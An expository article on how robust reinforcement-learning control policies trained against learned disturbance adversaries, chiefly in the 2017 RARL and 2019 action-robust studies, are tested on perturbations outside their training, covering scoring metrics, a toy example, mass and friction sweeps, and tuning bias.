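# Testing disturbance-robust control policies against perturbations they were not trained on

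## What it means to test a robust policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In robotics the program is usually a control policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot senses to its next action. Most training happens in a physics simulator, because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. But simulators are wrong in many small ways. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the real leg heavier, and a robot whose policy is closely tuned to one set of simulated physics can fall over under another. Robust reinforcement learning tries to prevent this. One of its main techniques trains the policy against an adversary, a second learned policy that pushes the robot about or tampers with its commands.

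Papers that use this technique usually report that the resulting policy is robust. The strength of that claim depends on how the policy was tested, and the tests vary widely.

Hopper is a standard task in this literature. It is a flat, one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with four rigid links (torso, upper leg, lower leg and foot) and three motorised joints. At every time step the policy reads 11 numbers, the joint angles and velocities among them, and outputs three joint torques. The simulator then works out where the body goes next and pays a reward for forward motion. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the total reward collected in it is the return. The simulator with its default parameters and no disturbance is the nominal environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return there:

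$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $r$ is the reward. Training algorithms usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, but this does not affect what follows. Some studies use a cost instead of a reward, so lower is better. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the controller minimise the cost and the adversary maximise it.

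### Training as a game

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set up the game that much of the later work builds on. On Hopper, their adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. Both players see the current state. The policy chooses its torques, the adversary chooses its force, and the simulator computes the next state from both. If the policy earns $r_t$ for that step, the adversary earns $-r_t$. The two rewards always sum to zero, hence the name zero-sum game, and the policy's problem becomes

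$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi,\nu)$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary: find the policy whose return is highest when the adversary does its worst. Nobody solves this exactly for a walking robot. Pinto and colleagues alternate instead. They hold the adversary fixed and train the policy for a while, then hold the policy fixed and train the adversary, and repeat. The adversary has to keep learning, they argue, because a policy facing a fixed opponent could overfit to that opponent's particular pushes.

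What the adversary can do depends on its channel, which is where it acts, and its bound, which is how hard it may act there. Pinto and colleagues let it apply forces to body parts they chose by hand. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, let it add its own numbers to the policy's action. They limit the policy's action to the range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's addition to the range from −0.25 to 0.25. Training with a bound of zero is the same as ordinary training, and as Pinto and colleagues point out, an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task, leaving nothing to learn.

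The idea comes from control theory, where it carries a guarantee. So-called H-infinity control looks at the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, takes the largest value of that ratio over every possible disturbance, and asks for a controller that keeps this largest value small. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) describes the equivalence with a zero-sum game, which holds under certain assumptions. For a linear system with a quadratic cost $J$, *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the solution as a saddle point, a pair of control $u^*$ and attack $h^*$ with

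$$J(u^*, h) \le J(u^*, h^*) \le J(u, h^*)$$

for every other control $u$ and attack $h$. The left-hand inequality is the guarantee. Whatever attack arrives, the controller pays no more than it pays against $h^*$.

Neural-network policies have no such inequality. Lee and Lee acknowledge this about their own method, which trains on a ratio modelled on the H-infinity one. They compute the ratio for one controller and one adversary, not as a maximum over all disturbances, so it gives no formal guarantee about disturbances in general. A policy's return against the adversary it trained with gives no such guarantee either, so researchers rely on tests instead of a proof.

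### Four scores for one frozen policy

Testing starts after training, when the policy can no longer adapt. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, freezes every policy and runs each on the same grid of conditions. Write $J(\pi;\nu,\xi)$ for the expected return of the frozen policy $\pi$ when adversary $\nu$ acts on a simulator with physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients. Let $\xi_0$ be the default parameters and let $\nu=0$ mean no adversary. Researchers report four numbers, often without saying which one supports their claim.

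The nominal return is what the policy earns when nothing is wrong:

$$S_{\text{nominal}} = J(\pi;\,0,\,\xi_0)$$

The return against the policy's own training adversary is available for free at the end of training:

$$S_{\text{own}} = J(\pi;\,\nu_{\text{train}},\,\xi_0)$$

The average score takes a set of $n$ test conditions, each with its own adversary or parameters, and gives the mean:

$$S_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi;\,\nu_i,\,\xi_i)$$

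The worst-case score takes the lowest value, either over the same finite set or over a whole class $\mathcal{N}$ of permitted adversaries:

$$S_{\text{worst}} = \min_{i}\, J(\pi;\,\nu_i,\,\xi_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad S_{\text{worst}} = \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}} J(\pi;\,\nu,\,\xi_0)$$

Of these, the return against the training adversary is the easiest to misread, because it depends on both the policy and the adversary and can't establish the quality of either on its own. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return may mean only that the adversary was weak, while a low one may mean either that the adversary was strong or that the policy was bad.

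A policy's average score across test conditions depends on which conditions are included. If most are mild, the average can be high even when the policy fails completely in one, and adding or dropping a few conditions can change which of two policies scores higher. A policy that is mediocre in every condition can also have the same average as one that is excellent in most and fails in a few.

The worst-case score is difficult to measure because the evaluator has to find the minimum. On a finite grid, the evaluator can test every condition, but each score is an estimate from a limited number of episodes (20 per condition for each training run in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues), and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall below the true minimum. For a class of adversaries, the estimate is too high instead. No one can try every adversary, so an evaluator trains one and reports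 the policy's score against it. A better adversary might lower that score further, so the reported score is only an upper limit on the true worst case. A high score can therefore result from a weak search for adversaries as well as from a robust policy.

One training method optimises the average score directly and needs no opponent. Domain randomization draws the simulator's parameters at random at the start of each episode, from ranges that the designer chose beforehand, and maximises the mean return over the draws:

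$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi;\,0,\,\xi)\big]$$

where $p(\xi)$ is the distribution of the draws, typically uniform over the ranges. Designers commonly vary mass, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust methods, note the consequence: the method does not optimise the worst case, and one should expect it to do well on an average taken over its own training distribution. It also has a price. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy that must cope with widely different physics may move conservatively even on the nominal robot and lose precision. The same work advises evaluators to check nominal performance and parameter settings that training left out. Domain randomization turns up throughout the literature as the rival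 that adversarial training has to beat, and a test on the randomized ranges themselves gives it home advantage.

### Three degrees of held out

A test condition is held out if neither training nor tuning used it. Tuning counts because a researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that scores best on a set of test conditions has fitted the policy to those conditions by hand. A held-out condition can be new in three ways, and each tests a very different ability of the policy.

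The mildest test uses a new adversary that acts through the same channel and under the same bound as the training adversary. Every force it can produce was already allowed during training, so only the pattern of forces is new. An evaluator can take an adversary from another training run (a swapped adversary) or train one from scratch against the finished policy (a retrained adversary). The retrained adversary is the harder test because it learns to exploit this particular policy's mistakes. A policy that fails at this stage learned to withstand little beyond the adversary it trained against.

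The next kind of test keeps a familiar type of perturbation but moves its strength or parameter value outside the training range. Chen and colleagues test a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in this way. Contact friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 in training, and one test sets it to 0.1. Link masses vary between 0.7 and 1.3 times their default in training, and one test uses 1.5 times. Commands arrive one to three steps late in training and four steps late at test. Only five of the 31 conditions in the G1 grid lie outside the reference range; six lie inside it, eighteen sit exactly on its edge, and two are nominal. The measured advantage of robust methods also depends on how far the test is from the nominal setting. On the benchmark's main grid, which covers locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving, robust methods as a group beat standard ones by 10.3 points on a normalised scale at the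 mildest level of perturbation. At the strongest level, both groups scored lower and the lead was 5.1 points.

The largest departure from training is a new kind of perturbation, such as a heavier body, a noisy sensor or a delayed command for a policy trained against pushes. Chen and colleagues describe each perturbation by, among other things, its magnitude, the quantity it changes, and its source, meaning where it enters the loop between robot and environment. Sources include the physics, observations, actions and timing. A larger magnitude gives a new strength, whereas a different source or quantity gives a new kind. In their single-source tests on Hopper, the method that performed best under perturbed actions was one that trains against an adversary that corrupts observations. They conclude that the perturbation a method is said to target does not reliably predict where it performs best.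 Robustness can therefore transfer between kinds of perturbation, but the transfer has to be measured.

Whether a condition is held out also depends on the policy. Halved friction is a training condition for a policy whose domain randomization included it, but a new kind of perturbation for a policy trained only with pushes. A table can still usefully compare the two under "friction × 0.5", provided the reader knows that only the first policy trained on that condition.

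### A toy example

The following hypothetical case simplifies an example from Vinitsky and colleagues about a robot walking in the wind.

A point on a line should stay at zero. Its position is $x$, the policy adds a correction $u$, and a force $w$ between −1 and +1 adds a push, so the next position is

$$x' = x + u + w$$

The penalty for a step is the distance of $x'$ from zero. Suppose the adversary in training always pushes with $w=+1$. Policy A has learned to cancel this push and applies $u=-x-1$. Policy B does not adjust for the push and applies $u=-x$. A's next position is therefore $w-1$, and B's is $w$.

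| Condition | Distance for A | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|
| $w=+1$ (A's training adversary) | 0 | 1 |
| $w=0$ (nominal) | 1 | 0 |
| $w=-1$ | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the three forces | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst of the three forces | 2 | 1 |

A is perfect against its training adversary but loses on every other score, including the nominal one, where it still compensates for a wind that is no longer there. An evaluator could still make A come out ahead, without being dishonest, by choosing the test forces 0.5 and 1, for which A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.75 (lower is better).

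B has the best possible worst case. Any policy leaves the point at some position $c = x+u$ before the force arrives, and the adversary can then push in the direction of $c$, making the distance $|c|+1$. This is smallest at $c=0$, which is where B leaves the point. However, alternating training need not find B. Retraining the adversary against A switches its force to −1. Retraining the policy against that force gives $u=-x+1$, the mirror image of A, and retraining the adversary again returns its force to +1. This cycle can repeat forever.

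This happens because the outcome depends on who commits first. The cost is 0 if the adversary must fix its push in advance, since the policy can then cancel it, and at least 1 if the policy must commit first. Pinto and colleagues write the value of their game as the same in either order. In the toy case, that is true only if the adversary may randomise, say by tossing a coin between +1 and −1, which gives every policy an expected cost of at least 1. Vinitsky and colleagues make the general objection that the game may have no equilibrium between two single fixed policies, yet most methods search for one.

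Random pushes would have done better here. A policy that trains while $w$ takes the values −1, 0 and +1 with equal chance minimises the average distance, and the minimum is again at $c=0$, so it arrives at B without an adversary. The example is contrived, and on a real robot a learned adversary may find dangerous pushes that random sampling would take very long to find. Still, the example shows why a careful study includes a random-disturbance control, a comparison policy that trains under random pushes of similar strength. Without one, a reader cannot tell what the adversary's learning contributed.

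### When a modelling error is a force

So far the toy test has changed only the force. Now suppose that the motor is stronger or weaker than the policy expects, so that the simulator multiplies the action by a gain $b$:

$$x' = x + b\,u + w$$

B still applies $u=-x$, and its position now follows $(1-b)\,x + w$. With $b=1$ this is the original case. For other values of $b$ between 0 and 2, the factor $1-b$ has a size below 1, and B still pulls the point back, but gradually. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. With $b=2.5$, a start at 0.1 and no outside force, the positions run −0.15, 0.23, −0.34, 0.51, −0.76, 1.14, and keep growing. B can withstand every force the adversary was allowed indefinitely, but a large enough error in the motor constant makes it unstable.

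The main argument for training with forces is that modelling errors can be treated as extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like an additional force at the contact points, against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues use this observation to hypothesise that a policy robust to all disturbances will also be robust to changed physics. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the idea more generally. The next state is a known function of state and control plus a second function that contains everything uncertain, and the adversary supplies the disturbances.

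The algebra is correct, and the toy case satisfies it:

$$x + b\,u + w \;=\; x + u + \big[(b-1)\,u + w\big]$$

The bracketed term is the equivalent force. Under policy B with $b=2.5$ and $w=0$, it equals $-1.5\,x$, which stays within the permitted range of −1 to +1 only while $|x| \le 2/3$. In the run above, the first five steps require equivalent forces of at most 0.76, which training covered. The sixth requires 1.14, and from then on the policy faces conditions that no permitted adversary could have produced.

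This force is dangerous because it depends on the policy's own action. Unlike a gust of wind, a gain error pushes harder when the robot corrects harder. *Additive-State-Decomposition Dynamic Inversion Stabilized Control for a Class of Uncertain MIMO Systems* (2012), from the control literature, likewise notes that when all uncertainty is lumped into a single disturbance term, the closed loop may become unstable if that term involves the control input.

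With a milder error of $b=1.5$, the point never diverges, but the gain error and the real gusts do more harm together than either would alone, where each would be fairly harmless. If the adversary pushes with full strength at the worst moments, the distance from zero gradually approaches 2, compared with B's worst case of 1 without the gain error.

A parameter error is therefore equivalent to a disturbance force only as long as that force stays within the adversary's channel and bound. The toy case has a single channel, so only the bound could fail, but robots have many channels. Extra mass in Hopper's torso acts like a force on the torso, through both its weight and its inertia, whereas the 2017 adversary pushes on the foot. Control theorists similarly distinguish matched disturbances, which enter where the control input enters, from unmatched ones, which enter elsewhere. *A survey of modularized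 backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) describes this distinction and notes that designs commonly assume a bounded disturbance of either sort. An adversary that adds to the policy's actions can only apply forces that the motors can produce. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own setup and say that their adversary cannot represent large changes in joint mass and friction.

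A delayed command does act through the motors, so it can be represented as an addition to the policy's action, equal to the old command minus the new one. If the policy has just switched a joint from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other, this addition has a magnitude of 2, eight times the most that the adversary of Vinitsky and colleagues may add.

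## The 2017 evaluation of robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues hypothesized that a policy trained against an adversary's forces will also cope with changed physics, and they tested this on five simulated tasks. They added a sixth task, Ant, in the version published at ICML later in 2017. They chose by hand where the adversary can push, which differs from task to task.

| Task | Robot | Where the adversary pushes |
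|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | a pole balancing on a sliding cart | the centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | a flat two-legged runner with six motorised joints | the torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | three links and two joints in a viscous fluid | the centre of the body |
| Hopper | a flat one-legged robot with three joints | the foot |
| Walker2d | a flat two-legged walker with six joints | both feet |
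| Ant | a four-legged robot with eight joints | all four feet |

The baseline in every comparison is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard training algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) also uses TRPO, for both the policy and the adversary, and all the networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether an adversary is present during training.

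The RARL and baseline policies may also have had different amounts of training. Both methods ran for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the other tasks, but one RARL iteration can include several policy updates, followed by more simulated episodes for the adversary. Pinto and colleagues do not give the number of updates in each phase, so readers can't check whether the two policies were trained equally.

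### Percentile curves

A training run can fail just because of its seed, the random starting point. According to Pinto and colleagues, only a small fraction of ordinary runs on a hard task like Walker2d produce a stable walk. They therefore trained 50 policies per task from different seeds, a large number for this kind of work, and plotted the results as percentile curves.

To draw such a curve, one sorts the final returns of a method's runs from lowest to highest,

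$$R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots \le R_{(50)}$$

and plots them in that order, with the percentile on the horizontal axis and the return on the vertical one. The height at 20 is the return that a fifth of the runs failed to exceed. The area under the curve corresponds to the mean over all runs, but the shape contains more than the mean does. Suppose that 10 of one method's runs end at 1,000 and the other 40 at 3,600, while all 50 runs of another method end at 3,080. The means are identical. The first curve starts low and jumps up at the 20th percentile, and the second is flat. Anyone who can afford only one training run should prefer the flat curve, and anyone who can afford fifty and keep the best should prefer the other.

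It is easy to misread the left end of these curves as a worst-case score. It does show a worst case, but over seeds. In the undisturbed version of the test, every point on the curve comes from the nominal environment. "Robust" here means that training usually works. This is a useful property, and quite a different one from withstanding a disturbance. (Nor do the curves compare like with like at each point: the tenth-worst RARL run and the tenth-worst baseline run share a rank and nothing else.)

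Without any disturbance at test time, RARL's mean return over the 50 policies was higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, the four tasks for which Pinto and colleagues plotted it. The percentile curves show clear gains on the first three, and RARL's runs also varied much less than the baseline's on Hopper.

### The best policy of each method

Pinto and colleagues also compared the best policy from each method, again with no disturbance. The last column shows the differences between the two methods' results.

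| Task | TRPO baseline | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +351 (6.9%) |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −4 (1.1%) |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −24 (0.7%) |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +436 (8.0%) |
| Ant | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 | +183 (3.5%) |

In the abstract, Pinto and colleagues write that their experiments "conclusively demonstrate" that the method makes training more stable, is robust to differences between training and test conditions, and beats the baseline even when no adversary is present. The table shows mixed results for the last claim. RARL's best policy beats the baseline on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, ties it on InvertedPendulum, and does very slightly worse on Hopper and Swimmer.

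The means over 50 runs support the claim better than the table does. On Hopper, the best baseline policy was as good as the best RARL policy or slightly better, but RARL's average was higher and its runs varied less. Adversarial training there seems to have reduced the number of bad runs without improving the best policy.

The exact differences in the table do not mean much, because each entry is the best of many runs, an extreme value that would change with another set of runs. The number after the ± is a standard deviation for a single policy, presumably over its test episodes. It does not measure how much the best policy would change if somebody repeated the whole experiment.

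Training with an adversary helped even when the adversary was absent from the test. Pinto and colleagues compare the method to hard-example mining, the practice of giving a learner more of the cases it gets wrong, which may explain the benefit. But pushes of any kind, including random ones, would also have taken the robot into states it does not usually visit, which could have rescued runs that would otherwise have got stuck. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

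### A new adversary for the finished policy

For the next test, Pinto and colleagues froze each baseline and RARL policy and trained a new adversary to disturb it. This was a harder test than swapping in an adversary trained against a different policy. The RARL policies again had higher percentile curves than the baseline policies.

However, the test adversary pushed on the same body parts as the training adversary. Pinto and colleagues themselves attribute the result to their policy having trained on "similar adversaries". The baseline had trained without any pushes, so its disadvantage is expected, and the result is little evidence of robustness to disturbances that act elsewhere on the body or take another form.

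These curves are also hard to interpret because they mix a policy's quality with its resistance to disturbance. Suppose a baseline run's return falls from 1,000 undisturbed to 900 against its adversary, while a RARL run's return falls from 3,500 to 2,500. The RARL run is still far higher on the plot, but it lost more, both in points and as a share of its return. RARL already had fewer bad runs without an adversary, so part of its lead under attack may come from that advantage. Plotting each policy's return without the adversary minus its return with it would have shown how much of the lead appeared only under attack.

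Pinto and colleagues do not report how many iterations the test adversary trained for, or whether each policy faced one attempt or the strongest of several. If the search was short, the curves overstate both methods' robustness, possibly by different amounts.

They also give no number for the maximum force, in training or at test. In the environment code that Pinto released, the maximum is a setting the user chooses, and the usage example sets it to 6 for InvertedPendulum. The omission matters more than it might seem, because the force limit is what determines how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues set out from a quantity called conditional value at risk. Let $\rho$ be a policy's return in an environment drawn at random from those it might meet, and let $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ be the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of those returns lie. The aim is then to maximise

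$$\rho_{\text{RC}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho \,\big|\, \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big]$$

which is the mean of the worst returns only. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the average over the worst tenth. RARL does not compute this. The adversary is supposed to steer the simulation towards such bad cases by itself, and the maximum force replaces $\alpha$: the stronger the adversary, the smaller and worse the tail on which the policy trains. Without the force, a reader knows that the policy trained on a bad tail but not on how bad a one. And although the method aims at the lower tail, none of the reported tests measures it across perturbations. They report means, standard deviations and percentiles over seeds.

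### Sweeps of mass and friction

The most informative tests used no adversary. Pinto and colleagues took policies trained at the standard mass and friction, changed one of the two in the simulator, and plotted the average return at each value. Neither method varied these parameters during training, so the changes were a new kind of perturbation for both and tested the hypothesis directly.

Pinto and colleagues report that RARL's policies generalised significantly better than the baseline's over the range of masses. The baseline's return dropped sharply as the friction coefficient moved away from its training value, while RARL's dropped less. They left Swimmer out of both sweeps because neither parameter affects it much, InvertedPendulum out of the friction sweep because friction plays no part there, and Ant out of the mass sweep because its policies hardly reacted to mass. These omissions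 are sensible, but they limit the sweeps to tasks where RARL could show a benefit.

The sweeps also cover very different ranges. The pendulum's mass is 4.89 in training, and the marks on the test axis go up to 250, about fifty times as much. HalfCheetah's torso has a mass of 6.36 in training, and the marks go from 3 to 8, about half to one and a quarter times the training value. "Robust to changes in mass" is true of both plots, but it covers a much wider range of masses for the pendulum.

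How new the perturbation really was depends on the channel. On Hopper, the trained adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air. Once the foot touched the ground, it pushed so as to counteract gravity and reduce friction. The mechanics of this are simple. A foot starts to slide when the horizontal force on it exceeds $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $N$ the force pressing the foot to the floor. If the adversary lifts the foot with a force $f$, the limit becomes

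$$\mu\,(N - f) \;=\; \mu\Big(1 - \frac{f}{N}\Big)N$$

so lifting away a fifth of the load has the same effect on sliding as lowering the friction coefficient by a fifth. A Hopper policy that trained against this adversary had, in effect, already practised on slippery floors. Its success in the low-friction part of the sweep is real, but the step from training to test was smaller than the change of label suggests. A heavier torso is a longer step for Hopper and Walker2d than for HalfCheetah, whose adversary can press down on the torso.

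### How to read a mass-friction heatmap

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, Pinto and colleagues varied mass and friction together and drew the result as a heatmap, a grid with friction along one side, torso mass along the other, and a colour in each cell for the average return. There is one map for each method. A cell at mass $m$ and friction $\mu$ shows something like

$$C(m,\mu) = \frac{1}{P\,K}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{i,k}(m,\mu)$$

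where $R_{i,k}$ is the return of policy $i$ in its $k$-th episode at those settings, $P$ is the number of policies and $K$ the number of episodes each one runs. Pinto and colleagues report neither $P$ nor $K$. The map could show the best policy of each method, or all fifty, and these would answer different questions. With all fifty, a dull colour may only mean that many of the policies were already poor before anyone touched the physics.

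The maps are best read outwards from the nominal cell, where both parameters have their training values. That cell shows how each method performs under training conditions, and the change from there reflects robustness. If the maps show the best policies, the nominal cells for Hopper should have nearly the same colour, since those policies scored 3590 and 3614. If the baseline's nominal cell is clearly worse, the map probably averages over many runs.

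The nominal cell is hard to find on these maps, though. Pinto and colleagues give the standard masses, 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper, but not the standard friction. A common version of the HalfCheetah model has a friction of 0.4, which lies between the axis marks at 0.35 and 0.5. The standard Hopper model has a friction of 2.0 on the foot and 0.9 on the rest of the body, while the marks on Hopper's axis run from 0.7 to 1.15. If that axis gives the friction of the foot, the training condition is not on the map, and every cell has lower foot friction than the undisturbed simulator.

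A single friction axis can also hide a difference between a robot's feet. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, the successor to the software that the 2017 study used. Its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* notes that an older model of the Walker2d robot had a friction of 0.9 on the right foot and 1.9 on the left. Pinto and colleagues included Walker2d in their one-dimensional friction sweep. If they used that model and gave both feet the same value, they also removed a left-right difference that the policies had trained with, and no point on the axis would reproduce the training conditions exactly.

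Each cell's colour shows an average over episodes, so very different behaviours can produce the same colour. On Hopper, an average of 1,800 may come from a robot that always hops at about half speed, or from one that hops perfectly in half its episodes and falls over at once in the rest. An engineer might accept the first robot but would reject the second. Walker2d has the same ambiguity. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, its episodes end by default when the torso leaves a permitted range of heights, and it earns a constant reward for each step before that. HalfCheetah is easier to interpret because, as the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* states, the current version never terminates early and runs for 1,000 steps. A low average there mostly means slow running.

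Finally, readers tend to average over a map's area, so a mostly bright map looks like a success. But the size of the bright region depends on where the evaluator chose to end the axes. Extending the friction range by a few columns on the slippery side could make the maps for the same two policies look much less impressive. Pinto and colleagues write that RARL earned significantly more for most combinations of mass and friction, but they don't give the number or size of the exceptions. They also don't report the worst-case score over the grid, which would be the return in the darkest cell of each map, or the worst-case score for the one-dimensional sweeps.

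### The comparisons that are missing

Pinto and colleagues argue for a learned adversary over a random or fixed one, but their argument about overfitting applies only to the fixed one. They also never train a policy under random forces for comparison. Their experiments therefore show that training with their learned adversary works better than training with no disturbance, but do not show how much of the improvement depends on the adversary learning.

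The evaluation also has no domain-randomization baseline. Pinto and colleagues explicitly object to the approach on the grounds that nobody can list every parameter that might differ between the simulator and the world. That is a fair argument for a more general method, but their own parameter tests vary only mass and friction, which anyone could have listed. They describe EPOpt, an existing method that varies such parameters during training and concentrates on the worst episodes, but they do not run it. EPOpt would have been a serious competitor on these tests, though it would have had the advantage of training on the kind of variation being tested. Lee and Lee's 2026 study of adversarial training does include domain randomization as a reference method without an adversary.

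A small, undated reproduction by Virji, Alhosh and Lo tests whether the main effect depends on TRPO, though it fills none of these gaps. They used the original environment code and two other training algorithms, TD3 and PPO, on three of the tasks, with learning curves averaged over five runs. With TD3, training against an adversary raised the mean return without disturbance from 4,564 to 5,122 on HalfCheetah and from 3,262 to 3,436 on Hopper, and the policies also held up better when the mass changed. With PPO, HalfCheetah showed no clear gain in the mass sweep, and its returns, 686 and 668, were about a seventh of those with TD3, so neither policy had really learned to run. Virji, Alhosh and Lo blame insufficient tuning for the poor PPO results. This is plausible, but it also weakens the favourable PPO results, such as the 1,879 against 705 on Hopper. Their disturbance test used random forces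 instead of a learned adversary, which shows that the gain with TD3 did not require a test opponent like the one in training.

The least examined part of the 2017 design is the choice of where and how hard to push the robot. Pinto and colleagues present this choice as an advantage because a designer can aim the adversary at the robot's weak points. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), RARL and related work assume that the set of possible disturbances has already been tuned so that preparing for the worst of them gives the best policy in deployment. The 2017 experiments try only one set of push locations per robot, so they do not show how the results would change with another. Vinitsky and colleagues later let a single adversary act on Hopper's joints instead, and it made no difference or did slight harm. They conjecture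 that the hand-placed forces of 2017 may explain why the earlier results were different.

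## The 2019 action-robust study: mass and noise sweeps, and what caused the gain

An adversary that interferes with the motor commands needs no hand-picked push points. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, built two adversaries of this sort, and a single number, $\alpha$, sets how much each can do. One replaces the policy's action: at each step, with probability $\alpha$, the simulator executes the adversary's action $b$ instead of the policy's action $a$. The other blends into it, so the simulator always executes

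$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b$$

For given $a$ and $b$, both adversaries shift the action by $\alpha(b-a)$ on average. With $\alpha=0.1$ and actions between −1 and 1, replacement leaves about 90% of steps unchanged but can fully reverse a joint's torque in the rest, while blending can shift the action at every step by up to 0.2. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden shove and blending to a constant force, such as the pull of extra weight.

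Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy in the replacement game need not randomise, and that the game's value is the same whichever player commits first. The blending game can lack both properties. In their counterexample, the reward is the square of the executed action. At $\alpha=0.1$, if a policy always plays 1, the adversary can reply with −1, giving an executed action of 0.8 and a reward of 0.64. A policy that picks −1 or 1 with equal probability averages at least 0.81, because the adversary can't know which way to push. The study still trains only policies that do not randomise, in both games. They acknowledge that this excludes randomised policies that may be better in the blending game.

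The training algorithm is a variant of DDPG, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the resulting return. The adversary is a second actor that learns to lower the critic's estimate.

### The sweeps and the Hopper results

Tessler and colleagues tested the policy without an adversary, in two sweeps. In one, they changed the robot's mass to values not included in training. In the other, they replaced the policy's actions with random ones, raising the probability of replacement in steps.

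The mass sweep is a harder test than the noise sweep for a policy trained with its actions replaced at probability $\alpha$, because the noise sweep goes beyond the training conditions only when the test probability exceeds $\alpha$. The baseline, ordinary DDPG, was trained with only its own exploration noise.

Tessler and colleagues first ran a tuning study on Hopper. They tried five values of $\alpha$ (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2), four ratios of actor updates to adversary updates (2, 5, 10 and 20 to one), and three exploration methods (no added noise, noise on the actions, and noise on the network's weights). They trained each configuration from 5 seeds and ran the final policies for 100 episodes over the range of unseen masses.

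With the replacing adversary, performance peaked at $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell off on both sides. The blending adversary often did about as well, but its results showed no clear pattern, and slight changes of setting could alter them radically. This fits somewhat poorly with the idea that blending resembles a change of mass, since the sweep varied mass.

The study settled on $\alpha=0.1$ for both replacement and blending. Replacement used noise on the weights and ten actor updates per adversary update. Blending used noise on the actions and one actor update per adversary update, although the paper's table of settings does not list that ratio. The study then used these settings on other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. On most of them, both methods beat the baseline with and without perturbations. Replacement did better than blending on Hopper but not on every task. Most of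 the evidence is in plots, so the size of the gains is hard to state exactly.

On InvertedPendulum, the policy trained against the replacing adversary performed worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: settings from Hopper may not suit other tasks, and a strong adversary can make balancing a pole impossible. Both could easily come down to $\alpha=0.1$ being too high for this task. A few runs with a smaller $\alpha$ would have helped to test this.

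### Tuning on the test sweep

The policies were not trained on the masses in the Hopper sweep, but the researchers used that sweep to choose $\alpha$, the update ratio and the exploration method. The Hopper mass results are therefore not held out, and part of the gain there comes from this selection.

Luck alone can produce a gain in this way. Suppose that neither the adversary nor any other setting affects the returns, that returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 500, and that each score is a mean over five seeds. Each score then has a standard error of $500/\sqrt{5} \approx 224$. If the adversarial method has 20 such scores to choose from, its best score lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true mean, or 418 points. If the baseline has only three, its best score lies on average 0.85 standard errors above, or 189 points. The adversarial method would then appear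 to win by about 230 points on average.

Lucky tuning alone probably does not explain the gain in the 2019 study. Tessler and colleagues passed over some higher-scoring configurations in favour of more stable ones, and the neighbouring $\alpha$ values 0.1 and 0.15 both did well, which pure luck would not often produce. But the robust method still had more settings to choose from than the baseline. Five values of $\alpha$ and four ratios already make 20 combinations, while the baseline had no adversary to tune, and they report only that they used the exploration method that worked best for the baseline.

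More seeds would reduce the effect of luck, but choosing a setting by its results on the sweep would still favour settings that suit the masses tested, even if they don't suit others.

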